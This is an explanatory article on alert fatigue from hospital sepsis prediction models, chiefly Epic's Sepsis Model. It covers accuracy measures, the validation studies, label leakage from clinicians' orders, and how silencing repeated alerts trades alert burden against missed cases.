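# Alert fatigue from AI clinical prediction models such as the Epic Sepsis Model

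## How hospital prediction alerts work and what alert fatigue is

Many hospitals run prediction models inside their electronic health records, the software in which staff chart vital signs, order tests and prescribe drugs. The models estimate which patients are developing a dangerous condition, and the software warns a nurse or doctor. Epic Systems, an American maker of such software, supplies two of these models, the Epic Sepsis Model and the Epic Deterioration Index. The index scores the risk that a patient will soon die or need emergency help or intensive care. Most of the warnings are false. Staff who receive many false warnings may start ignoring the true ones too, a problem clinicians call alert fatigue.

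Sepsis is life-threatening organ damage that results from the body's response to an infection. Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues (2026), in *Surviving Sepsis Campaign*, the main international treatment guideline, estimate that it causes about 49 million cases and 13 million deaths a year. *Machine learning for predicting mortality in patients with sepsis* cites a higher estimate of 21.4 million deaths in 2021. Doctors want to catch sepsis early because treatment is urgent. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's online *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* recommends antibiotics ideally within one hour of recognizing probable sepsis, and within three hours of first suspicion if sepsis is only possible and the patient is not in shock. The guideline panel rated the evidence for those time limits as very low in certainty, but lead author Hallie Prescott said in CHEST Physician's *Updated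 sepsis guidelines balance rapid treatment initiation, antibiotic stewardship* that "the faster you can diagnose sepsis and initiate treatment, the better patients do."

Sepsis is hard to recognize because no single test rules it in or out, and blood cultures are positive in only 10 to 20% of cases. Researchers who label cases afterwards use different criteria, so two studies of the same model may count different patients as having sepsis.

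### From checklists to models

Hospitals first screened for sepsis with rule-based scores, which check vital signs and test results against fixed cut-offs. Two common ones are SIRS (systemic inflammatory response syndrome) and NEWS (the National Early Warning Score). Roberts, Akbar and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of a Sepsis Alert System at a Veterans Affairs Medical Center*, describe an automated version. The software raised an alert when a patient outside intensive care met several SIRS criteria within 24 hours, such as a temperature above 38°C or more than 20 breaths a minute, signs that many people without sepsis also have.

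A prediction model replaces the fixed cut-offs with weights that its developer has fitted to past patients' records, and it can use far more of the chart. Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018 and a redesigned one in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that, by Epic's own count, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals used the second version in August 2025, and more than 100 organizations still used the first. In the guideline, Prescott and colleagues strongly recommend that hospitals screen acutely ill, high-risk patients, but the tools they name are rule-based scores. On artificial intelligence, they say only that future comparative research may inform practice.

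### The path of an alert

For a patient on an ordinary ward, the Epic software recalculates a score from 0 to 100 about every 15 minutes from the data then in the record, such as vital signs, blood counts and drug orders. In the first version, the score is the percent chance that the patient will develop sepsis in the next six hours, according to Karandeep Singh, then at the University of Michigan, whom Piatek quotes in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. A higher score still means a higher risk in the second version, but Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) caution in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* that it is not an absolute probability.

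An alert appears only when a patient's score reaches a threshold, which each hospital chooses. Michigan set the first version to alert at 6, and Singh said that many other institutions used 5 or 6. For the second version, Epic suggested starting at 25. Wong and colleagues found that catching 60% of sepsis cases required a threshold of 14 in one health system and 37 in another, so a hospital that copies a neighbor's threshold may get a very different number of alerts.

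Hospitals choose what happens after a patient's score crosses the alert threshold. *Alert to Action* (Fixler, Oliaro and colleagues, 2023) describes the setup at Ochsner Health, a hospital system in Louisiana and Mississippi. Ochsner sorted patients into four risk bands and showed interruptive alerts only for the top two. The alert appeared when a doctor entered an order or a note, and the doctor could use it to start the hospital's sepsis protocol and a shared timer. The doctor could also decline by choosing a reason. "The patient does not clinically have sepsis" and "treatment is already adequate" each silenced the alert for 24 hours. "Chart review" also silenced it for 24 hours, but only for that doctor, and comfort care silenced it for the rest of the stay.

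Nurses got a different alert with three questions, about symptoms of infection, vital signs, and new organ dysfunction. If the nurse answered yes to all three, they could order a lactate test, check vital signs more often, and start the timer. Answering no to any question silenced the alert for 24 hours.

Between March and September 2022, staff at 14 Ochsner sites began 1,959 of these screenings. The answer to all three questions was yes in 237 of them, and the nurse started the protocol in 39 of those, or about 16%. In another 182, the nurse recorded that appropriate care was already under way. Fixler and colleagues compared the 16% with the 8 to 12% of all Ochsner alerts that led to any action. That comparison makes the sepsis tool look better than it should, because the 237 patients had already passed a three-question filter, and nurses started the protocol in 2% of all screenings.

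Some hospitals send the alerts to someone other than bedside staff. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* describes how Duke University Hospital, which built its own model, chose rapid response nurses to triage the alerts because experience with an earlier alert system had suggested that frontline staff had too much alert fatigue to be the right recipients.

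### How to measure accuracy

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag. A nurse looking at an alert instead needs to know how likely it is to be correct. This is the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct or of flagged patients who have the condition. One divided by the positive predictive value is the number needed to evaluate, which is how many alerts or flagged patients staff must check, on average, to find one true case.

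The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the figure that studies usually put first. It is the probability that the model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It summarizes the ranking of patients across all thresholds. It therefore cannot tell a hospital how many alerts a particular threshold will produce. For that one needs the prevalence, meaning the share of patients who have the condition:

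share of patients flagged = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

The first term is the true flags and the second is the false flags. The positive predictive value is the first term divided by the sum of the two.

A hypothetical example shows how false flags can outnumber true ones. Of 1,000 patients, 40 have sepsis. A model with 60% sensitivity flags 24 of them and misses 16. If its specificity is 90%, it also flags 10% of the 960 patients without sepsis, which is 96 people. Staff therefore see 120 flags, of which 1 in 5 is correct. If only 20 of the patients had sepsis, the same model would produce 12 true flags and 98 false ones. Staff would see almost as many flags, 110 in total, but only about 1 in 9 would be correct.

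| Invented case, 1,000 patients | Sensitivity | Specificity | True flags | False flags | Cases missed | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 with sepsis | 60% | 90% | 24 | 96 | 16 | 1 in 5 |
| 20 with sepsis | 60% | 90% | 12 | 98 | 8 | about 1 in 9 |
| 40 with sepsis, higher threshold | 40% | 95% | 16 | 48 | 24 | 1 in 4 |
| 40 with sepsis, lower threshold | 80% | 80% | 32 | 192 | 8 | 1 in 7 |

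The same arithmetic applies to rule-based scores. Prescott and colleagues cite a comparison on 221,429 ambulance records in which NEWS2, an updated NEWS, did best, with a sensitivity of 73.1% and a specificity of 81.6%. Its positive predictive value was 6.5%, so clinicians would have to check about 15 flagged patients to find each true case. Those three figures imply that fewer than 2 in 100 of the patients had sepsis, and when a condition is that rare, most of the patients flagged by even a good score don't have it.

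The lower rows of the table show the trade-off in moving the threshold. In the invented case, raising it halves the false flags but leaves eight more patients with sepsis unflagged. People disagree about whether to set it high or low. The guideline panel wants high sensitivity, to limit missed cases. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* included a statement from Epic that a higher threshold, with fewer false positives, would suit attending physicians and nurses. The right threshold depends partly on who receives the alert and how much work each check takes. A hospital can remove the trade-off only with a model that better separates patients who have sepsis from those who don't.

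### Counting patients or counting alerts

This section has so far counted each patient once, but the model scores the same patient every 15 minutes, or 96 times a day. Wong and colleagues found that the median number of scores per patient ranged from 11 to 93 across four health systems, and at Oregon Health & Science University a quarter of patients had 402 or more. An analyst can judge the model once per hospital stay (encounter-level analysis) or judge each score by whether sepsis followed within a set number of hours (prediction-level analysis).

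Counting by score nearly always makes a model look worse than counting by patient. Suppose a model scores patients every 15 minutes. One patient with heart failure stays above the threshold for ten hours and never develops sepsis, while another crosses it two hours before sepsis begins. Counting by patient gives one false flag and one true one, while counting by score gives 40 false and 8 true. Long stays add to this imbalance. So do patients who set off alerts on their first day but develop sepsis on their fourth, because the early alerts fall outside the prediction window and count as false.

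Tuttle and colleagues compared two ways of counting false alerts on 31,951 hospital stays in the Tufts Medicine system around Boston, where the second version of the model was running with its scores hidden from staff. At a threshold of 25, they found 6 false alerts for each true one when they counted by patient. When they instead checked each hour of the same stays for whether sepsis followed within eight hours, they found 24 false alerts for each true one. They argue that the per-patient method is biased. For a patient with sepsis, it takes the highest score in the eight hours before onset and discards earlier false alarms. Patients without sepsis had a median stay of under five hours, against nearly seven days for those with it, so there was little time for false alerts to occur.

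Most hospitals would not let an alert fire every 15 minutes, and many silence further alerts about a patient for a set time, as Ochsner did. The number of pop-ups a nurse sees is then somewhere between one per flagged patient and one per score above the threshold.

### Alert fatigue

Alert burden is the number of alerts that staff must handle. Alert fatigue is a decline in staff's attention or response to alerts because they receive too many, especially uninformative ones. Alruwaili, Paul-Chima and Nneoma (2026), in *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, define it similarly and add poor fit with the clinical workflow as a cause. Staff can have a heavy alert burden without fatigue if they are disciplined or the alerts are easy to check.

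Writers on sepsis models often conflate the number of alerts with alert fatigue. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), which tested the first version of Epic's model at Michigan, reported alerts on 18% of hospitalizations and called this "a large burden of alert fatigue", although the researchers had counted alerts and had not measured anyone's attention. Singh was more careful, and said the 24-hospital count he described to Piatek "does not quantify alert fatigue."

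Alert fatigue is hard to measure because it is partly a state of mind. Researchers usually use a proxy, the override rate, which is the share of alerts that clinicians dismiss. But a clinician is right to dismiss a false alert, and the Ochsner nurses who declined the protocol mostly did so because the patient was already getting care. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, call the concept "poorly understood and inconsistently measured". The older literature on bedside monitors has a similar problem. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, a scoping review, set out to harmonize the definitions of alarm fatigue and found that many publications described it only loosely.

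Alert fatigue has two main proposed explanations. The first is cognitive overload, in which clinicians receive more information than they have the time or mental effort to sort, so they miss relevant alerts among irrelevant ones. The second is desensitization, in which clinicians respond less to an alert after seeing it repeatedly, however busy they are. The explanations can both be true, but they suggest different remedies. Hospitals could address overload by sending fewer uninformative alerts or simplifying clinicians' work, and could address desensitization by retiring old alerts or changing how they look.

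Newton and colleagues interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australian hospitals. Some described the effort of interpreting alerts, while others described clicking them away unread, which one compared to whack-a-mole. One doctor described paying attention again for a while, then becoming less attentive after a long time without anything going wrong. The doctors also said that some alerts they dismissed within a moment had still been useful as a nudge, which is another reason to distrust the override rate.

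Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested the two accounts in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. They used records from January 2010 to June 2013 for 112 primary care clinicians at a network of community health centers in and around New York City. The records included about 1.27 million clinical reminders (for example, that a vaccine was due or a diabetic patient needed a blood test) and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. The median clinician received some 4,200 reminders a year and accepted 19% of them. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts.

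If clinicians ignore alerts because they are overloaded, they should accept a smaller share of them as their work grows in amount or complexity and as more of the alerts are uninformative. Ancker and colleagues could not judge each of 1.6 million alerts by hand, so they used repeats as a proxy for uninformative alerts. They counted an alert as a repeat if the same clinician had already received it about the same patient that year. Repeats made up 26% of a typical clinician's reminders and 32% of the drug alerts.

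The results mostly supported the overload explanation. The likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% for each additional reminder per visit, and by 10% for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of repeats. The number of patients or visits a clinician had per year made no difference. However, clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, which the researchers thought might reflect an unmeasured trait of their patients, such as the number of drugs they took. The pattern for drug alerts was similar but weaker, since acceptance was already so near zero that it could not fall much further.

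Ancker and colleagues looked for desensitization by tracking six new reminders, expecting acceptance to peak early and then decline. Only acceptance of a flu vaccine reminder for patients over 65 followed that pattern, and it may have declined because many patients have already had the shot elsewhere by late in the season. These results are evidence against desensitization, but they don't rule it out. The test was small, with six reminders and 46 clinicians, and people who already receive thousands of alerts a year may already be desensitized when a new one is introduced. Ancker and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

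The study was also observational. It compared clinicians who received many alerts with clinicians who received few, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. The alerts were reminders and drug warnings in outpatient clinics, where a missed alert seldom means a death within days. None came from a machine-learning model or concerned sepsis. The finding about repeated alerts is probably the most relevant to hospital wards, because a model that rescores every patient four times an hour will repeat alerts unless someone limits them.

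## Tests of the first Epic Sepsis Model

Karandeep Singh and his colleagues at the University of Michigan published the best-known test of the first Epic Sepsis Model in 2021. Epic had developed the model on about 405,000 patient encounters from three other health systems and reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. Singh's team examined the model's scores for 27,697 adults during 38,455 hospitalizations at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019, and found an AUROC of 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The scores also matched the actual rates of sepsis poorly.

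The researchers counted a hospitalization as sepsis if it met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. They also counted hospitalizations in which the patient had a diagnosis code for sepsis, two SIRS criteria and one sign of organ dysfunction, all within six hours. By this definition, 2,552 hospitalizations (7%) involved sepsis.

At Michigan's alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalizations and missed 1,709 sepsis cases. The other figures in the table can be calculated by subtraction.

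| Michigan, 2018–2019 | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached 6 | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Score stayed below 6 | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model caught a third of the sepsis cases. Of the patients it flagged, 12% had sepsis, compared with 7% of all patients, so a flagged patient was less than twice as likely to have sepsis as the average patient.

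Singh's team also looked at whether the model would have helped doctors treat patients sooner. They called antibiotics timely if the patient received them before sepsis began or within three hours afterwards. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who did not get timely antibiotics, or 7% of all 2,552 sepsis cases. Some readers mistook the 7% for a share of the patients whom doctors had missed, which is a much smaller group.

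Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that 60% of the 1,709 patients whom the model missed received timely antibiotics anyway. About 680 did not. Adding the 183 patients whom the model flagged before late treatment gives a total of roughly 870 patients treated late, of whom the model flagged about one in five. That share is higher than the 7% calculated across all sepsis patients, but most of the patients who could have gained from an alert still would not have set one off.

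The same article gives two figures for the number needed to evaluate. If the software alerts once per patient, when the score first reaches the threshold, staff would have to check 15 patients to find one who develops sepsis during the stay. If staff recheck the patient every time the score is above the threshold, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, the figure is 109.

The figure of 15 does not match the study's own counts. Dividing the 6,971 flagged hospitalizations by the 843 flagged correctly gives about 8, and Singh also gave 8 in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Fifteen is roughly how many patients staff would have to check to find one case if they picked patients at random, since about 1 in 15 hospitalizations involved sepsis. The correct figure of 8 is still poor, but it means the model roughly halved that number.

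The figure of 109 is much higher because it counts every score above the threshold, and at most 16 of a patient's 96 daily scores can fall in the four hours before sepsis begins. It is closer to a worst case than to what a nurse would normally experience.

These figures describe alert burden, but the researchers did not measure alert fatigue. Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained of too many, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, but that was after the study period.

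### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the findings. In a statement to Healthcare IT News, the company called the researchers' setup hypothetical and said they had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team wanting to "cast a wide net." It added that a hospital would normally tune the model before using it.

However, the threshold was within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic itself suggested, and Michigan's hospital operations committee had chosen 6 for its real alerts, as Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) report in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. A higher threshold would have reduced the 6,128 false flags but added to the 1,709 missed cases, which were already two-thirds of all sepsis cases. The threshold also cannot explain the low AUROC, which does not depend on it.

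Epic also argued that the model would likely have identified 183 patients "who otherwise might have been missed." This is a fair point, since a third of the patients with sepsis received antibiotics late. But staff would have had to check 6,971 flagged patients to find those 183, or about 38 for each one. Late antibiotics also don't prove that nobody noticed the sepsis. A doctor may have suspected it and waited for a test result, or the pharmacy may have been slow.

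Different definitions of sepsis better explain the gap between Michigan's result and Epic's. Singh gave this explanation himself and accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong under its own definition. Epic counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and set the onset at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or lab work. Singh objected that billing practices vary between hospitals and that clinicians sometimes miss sepsis. A model developed this way learns to predict which cases clinicians recognize as sepsis and when they recognize them.

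Michigan's definition also used diagnosis codes, but only alongside abnormal vital signs or test results. The timing of onset probably explains more of the gap than the codes do. Kamran and colleagues later used a single definition of sepsis, and the AUROC still ranged from 0.47 to 0.87 depending on which scores they included.

Epic also defended the model by arguing that older tools are worse. Emily Barey, its director of nursing informatics, said in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* that the model alerted for 27% fewer patients than scores such as SIRS and found about 10% more of the patients with sepsis. Both numbers came from Epic's own analysis. She added that UCHealth in Colorado saw 19% fewer alerts than with the Modified Early Warning Score, another rule-based score.

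Singh's team compared the model with doctors' treatment times, so their results don't show whether it does better than SIRS. The claim that it produces fewer alerts is plausible, but SIRS is easy to improve on. If the 27% reduction had held at Michigan, SIRS would have flagged about 25% of patients compared with 18% for Epic's model, which is still a lot of patients to check.

The claim that Epic's model finds more cases is more doubtful. TechTarget's *Epic Sepsis Prediction Model Lacks Clinical Decision Support Timeliness* describes an independent comparison of the model with SIRS and two organ failure scores. Epic's model was more accurate than the others at higher thresholds, but its alerts came later and it missed more cases. It may therefore have produced fewer alerts partly because it missed patients with sepsis.

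### Learning from doctors' suspicions

Barey told Siwicki that the model uses 50 variables, including medication orders. Suppose a doctor sees a feverish, confused patient at noon, suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics. At 12:15 the model processes the order and raises the patient's score above the threshold, which triggers an alert. At 3 p.m. the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. A researcher who looks back at the record will count the alert as a correct prediction made almost three hours early, even though the doctor already suspected sepsis before it appeared.

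Label leakage occurs when a model's inputs contain traces of the outcome it is meant to predict. A sepsis model can score well in tests by learning that patients who receive sepsis treatment tend to have sepsis. Jenna Wiens, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, suspects that some of the data used by Epic's model "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion" (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, 2024).

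Wiens, Kamran and their colleagues tested this on 77,582 Michigan hospitalizations between October 2018 and December 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. They treated an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that a clinician had begun to suspect sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria for sepsis.

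They then measured the model's accuracy three times, each time leaving out more of the later scores. They used a patient's highest remaining score to represent the whole hospitalization, again with a threshold of 6.

| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
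| Before the criteria and before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The AUROC of 0.87 is the least useful of these results because it includes scores from after sepsis had begun. The AUROC of 0.62 is almost the same as the one Singh's team found using scores from before onset. When the researchers also removed everything after the first order, the model did no better than chance. Its positive predictive value was 5%, about the same as the share of all patients who had sepsis, so staff could have found about as many cases by checking the same number of patients at random.

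The AUROC was 0.53 when the researchers removed only the scores that followed a blood culture order, and 0.61 when they removed only those that followed an order for fluids. This is roughly what one would expect if the scores reflected doctors' suspicion of infection, since a blood culture tests for infection and doctors give fluids for many other reasons.

Part of the drop may have occurred because the record contains less information early in a stay, when any model would be less accurate. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 clinical orders on record when the first of the four orders came, compared with 79 when they met the criteria. To check this explanation, Kamran and colleagues grouped patients by the number of orders available. The model did worse before treatment in every group, although the gap was smaller where there was more data.

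They also built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. When they excluded predictions made after the first order, its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. The larger drop supports the suspicion that Epic's model relies on doctors' behavior. But the simple model used no orders and its AUROC still fell by 0.09, so more than half of the 0.15 drop for Epic's model may simply reflect how hard it is to predict sepsis that early.

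The method may also have somewhat understated the performance of both models. It used each patient's highest score, and patients who are scored for longer have more chances to reach a high one. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within about five hours, while patients without it stayed for a median of 86 hours. This difference could help explain why the AUROC was below 0.5, which would otherwise mean that patients heading for sepsis looked slightly healthier than the rest.

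The orders are also an imperfect sign of suspicion. A surgeon may order antibiotics to prevent an infection, and the researchers could not tell which patients a doctor would have missed without help. The 0.47 figure is therefore not an exact measure of the model's value to clinicians.

The model flagged 79% of sepsis cases at some point in the stay but only 20% before a clinician had placed one of the four orders. Most of its correct alerts therefore came after someone had started to act. These alerts count as true positives in a test, but they add to alert fatigue because they interrupt doctors who have already ordered cultures.

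### Results from other hospitals

Both of these studies used patients from one university hospital, and the model's accuracy varies a good deal between hospitals. In 2023 Lyons and colleagues tested it at nine hospitals in one network, on more than 800,000 encounters between January 2020 and June 2022. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The researchers suggest that this is because sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in patients who are already very ill.

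*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) includes figures for each hospital, which Lyons and colleagues supplied. The AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 and tended to be lower where sepsis was more common. About 12% of encounters involved sepsis in the two hospitals with the lowest AUROCs, compared with 4 to 5% in the two with the highest. There were exceptions, such as a hospital with a sepsis rate of 8% and an AUROC of 0.70. The result is still awkward for Epic, because the hospitals with the most sepsis have the most reason to want a warning system.

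Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, studied two county emergency departments in Houston during 2023. The alert threshold was 6, as at Michigan, but alerts appeared in 7,183 of 145,885 encounters (4.9%), compared with 18% of hospitalizations at Michigan. The Houston figure covers all adults who came to the emergency department, while the Michigan patients had all been admitted. The Houston alert also appeared only if a clinician opened the patient's chart.

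The accuracy of those alerts depends on the time window used to count sepsis cases. Of the 7,183 encounters with an alert, 2,253 involved sepsis at some point in the hospital stay, a positive predictive value of 31.4%. Only 550 involved sepsis within six hours after the alert, which lowers the value to 7.6%. Staff would have to check about 3 flagged patients to find one case by the first measure and about 13 by the second.

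The six-hour figure understates the model's performance because it counts alerts for 1,703 patients who did have sepsis as false alarms, while the whole-stay figure overstates it by counting alerts that came too late as successes. In half of the encounters with both an alert and sepsis, the alert came after sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes. Another 3,180 patients had sepsis but no alert.

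Ostermayer and colleagues identified sepsis partly by whether a doctor had ordered blood cultures and antibiotics. Because the alerts were live, they may have prompted some of those orders, which would make the model look more accurate than it was.

Patel and colleagues at Northwell Health in New York combined the published tests of several Epic models. For the first sepsis model, they calculated a pooled AUROC of 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70). The whole interval is below the range of 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

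The pooled figure rests on less evidence than its total of 922,754 patients suggests. It comes from three studies, by Singh's team, Kamran and colleagues, and Lyons and colleagues. The two Michigan studies overlap in time, so many of the same hospitalizations probably count twice, and the nine hospitals in Lyons's network supply nine of the eleven results. The meta-analysis used Kamran and colleagues' 0.62 for predictions made before patients met sepsis criteria, so the pooled figure still includes predictions made after doctors had begun treatment. The results also varied so much between hospitals that Patel and colleagues warn against using the average to predict the model's performance at any one hospital.

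Epic replied in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* that the meta-analysis mostly covered its first-generation models. This is correct for sepsis, since all three sepsis studies tested the first version. Epic's spokesperson said hospitals can fit the current version to their own patients, and pointed to the 2026 test by Wong and colleagues, which found an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 across four health systems. The older results matter to the many organizations that were still using the first version in 2025.

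## Tests of the second version and of the deterioration index

Epic rebuilt its sepsis model for the 2022 release. The first version was a penalized logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. The second is a gradient-boosted tree model, a series of small decision trees in which each new tree is fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. Trees can account for combinations of inputs, so a fast heart rate can count for more in a patient whose blood pressure is also low. Epic started with 900 candidate variables, and the finished model has 66 features, according to Tuttle and colleagues.

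Wong and colleagues suggest that the first version performed poorly because it used antibiotics as an input, Epic had judged it against non-clinical labels, and it transferred badly to new hospitals. They say the second version addresses these problems. Epic trained it to predict sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that combines suspected infection with worsening organ function. Hospitals can also adjust the model's parameters using their own past patients' records.

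By Epic's count, 731 hospitals used the second version in August 2025. For the first version, the company gave only the number of organizations, so it is unclear which version more hospitals used.

### Results in four health systems

Wong's team, which included Karandeep Singh, ran the largest test of the second version. They studied 227,091 encounters between August 2023 and March 2025 at the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU), six Emory hospitals in Georgia, and MetroHealth in Cleveland. An encounter could be a few hours in the emergency department or a stay of several weeks. All four systems had tuned the model before switching it on. To compare the systems, the researchers set each one's threshold so that the model flagged 60% of that system's sepsis cases.

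| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Specificity | Positive predictive value | Encounters flagged (calculated) | Alerts per case within 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 83% | 13% | 19% | 35 |
| OHSU | 6.4% | 0.85 | 88% | 26% | 15% | 26 |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 94% | 25% | 8% | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 96% | 20% | 5% | 21 |

The share of encounters flagged can be calculated from the other columns. At Michigan it is 60% × 4.1% + 17% × 95.9%, or about 19%. At MetroHealth it is 60% × 1.8% + 4% × 98.2%, or about 5%. The same product, set to catch the same share of cases, would flag nearly four times the share of encounters at Michigan as at MetroHealth. The last column counts every 15-minute score above the threshold as an alert.

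The model did best at Emory and MetroHealth, where 72% and 60% of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan and 44% at OHSU. Sepsis that begins in the hospital is harder to predict, and Michigan and OHSU are referral centers that take the most complicated cases. The number of minor visits probably matters too. Half of MetroHealth's encounters lasted about five hours or less. Patients with minor problems, such as a sprained ankle, are easy to tell from patients with sepsis, so many such visits raise the specificity and the AUROC without making the model any better on a ward.

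The 60% sensitivity excludes patients who met the sepsis criteria in the first hour, before the result of a complete blood count, a routine test, was available. The researchers left them out because the model cannot score reliably in that hour without the result. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the model caught 42% of Michigan's cases. Many of the excluded patients were probably visibly ill on arrival, though, so an alert could hardly have come before the doctor noticed.

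Michigan's 19% is close to the 18% of hospitalizations that the first version flagged in the 2021 study, but the two figures are only roughly comparable. At the threshold used in 2021, the first version caught a third of sepsis cases, compared with 60% in the newer test. The earlier study also defined sepsis differently and covered only admitted patients. The newer test included people who went home from the emergency department, which makes its figure lower than it would be for admitted patients alone.

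A fairer comparison uses the same patients for both versions, which was possible because the first version kept running in the background. The second version was better at every site and every threshold. At 60% sensitivity, the first version's positive predictive value was 7 to 14%, compared with 13 to 26% for the second. To find one case of sepsis, staff would have to check about 7 to 14 flagged patients with the first version and 4 to 8 with the second.

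Kamran and colleagues had found that the first version's accuracy at Michigan fell to chance once they removed scores that followed a doctor's first orders. The second version also did much better in a similar check by Wong and colleagues, which used orders for antibiotics, lactate tests and cultures. Its AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03. Among the cases that the model caught, the median warning came 7.1 hours before the first such order at Michigan and 1.4 hours before it at Emory.

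There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. The researchers counted a patient as having suspected infection only if staff took a culture and gave at least two doses of antibiotics, so the data leave out patients whose sepsis nobody treated, who had the most to gain from a warning. The alerts were also live, as in the Houston study, and may have prompted some of the orders that made a case count as sepsis. The second problem is probably small, because the hospitals had already been using alerts from the first version and sepsis rates did not change after the switch.

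### Judging patients and judging scores

The second version looks worse when researchers judge each score separately. In the four health systems, the AUROC for sepsis within the next 12 hours was 0.75 to 0.85. Tuttle and colleagues found a much larger drop at Tufts Medicine, from 0.86 when they counted each patient once to 0.62 when they checked the same patients hour by hour. The positive predictive value fell from 14.5% to 4%, or from 6 false alerts for each true one to 24.

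Part of the gap comes from the per-patient method, which for patients with sepsis uses only the highest score in the eight hours before onset. That window can contain up to 32 scores, and one high score is enough to count as a success even if the other 31 are low. Doctors cannot choose scores this way because they don't know when sepsis will begin.

For patients without sepsis, the method takes the highest score of the whole stay, so a single spike counts as a false alert. This should make the model look worse, but the short stays at Tufts limited the effect. In Kamran and colleagues' data, patients without sepsis stayed for days, so the same rule may have made the first version look worse than it was. The direction of the bias therefore depends on which patients are in the study.

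The hour-by-hour method is also a harder test. At each hour from the second onward, the researchers took a patient's highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. They then averaged the hourly results, giving more weight to hours with more patients. At hour 20, the model has to identify the next sepsis case among patients still in the hospital, after most of the healthier ones have gone home. Ranking a very sick new arrival above someone recovering on day three does not improve the model's result.

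This averaging probably explains more of the difference between the two studies than tuning does. Tufts used the untuned version of the model, and Tuttle and colleagues expect tuning to improve it. But the untuned model's per-patient AUROC of 0.86 was already within the range that the four systems got from tuned models. Tuttle and colleagues also cite a test of a tuned version in which the AUROC was 0.89 per hospitalization and only 0.05 lower, at 0.84, per prediction. The 0.62 suggests that the model may time its alerts poorly, but it is not directly comparable to the 0.75 to 0.85.

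The alert burden at Tufts also varied greatly with age. Judging from the sensitivity and specificity for each age group, at a threshold of 25 the model would flag about 1% of stays by patients under 34 and 35% of stays by patients over 69. Staff on a geriatric ward would therefore get alerts for a much larger share of stays than the hospital average of 14%.

### Silencing repeated alerts

Both teams simulated a rule that silences further alerts about a patient for eight hours after each alert that appears. Wong and colleagues found that the rule greatly reduced the number of alerts. They recommend silencing, but note that it "cannot improve alert accuracy." In the Tufts simulation, the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, which is barely better than chance.

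Tuttle and colleagues think this happens because patients who later develop sepsis often set off a false alert early in their stay, which causes the software to hide alerts closer to onset. Suppose a patient's score crosses the threshold at 8 a.m. and stays high, and sepsis begins at 4:30 p.m. The first alert comes eight and a half hours before onset, just outside the prediction window, so it counts as false. The software then hides further alerts until 4 p.m., including those that would have been correct, and the next one appears half an hour before onset.

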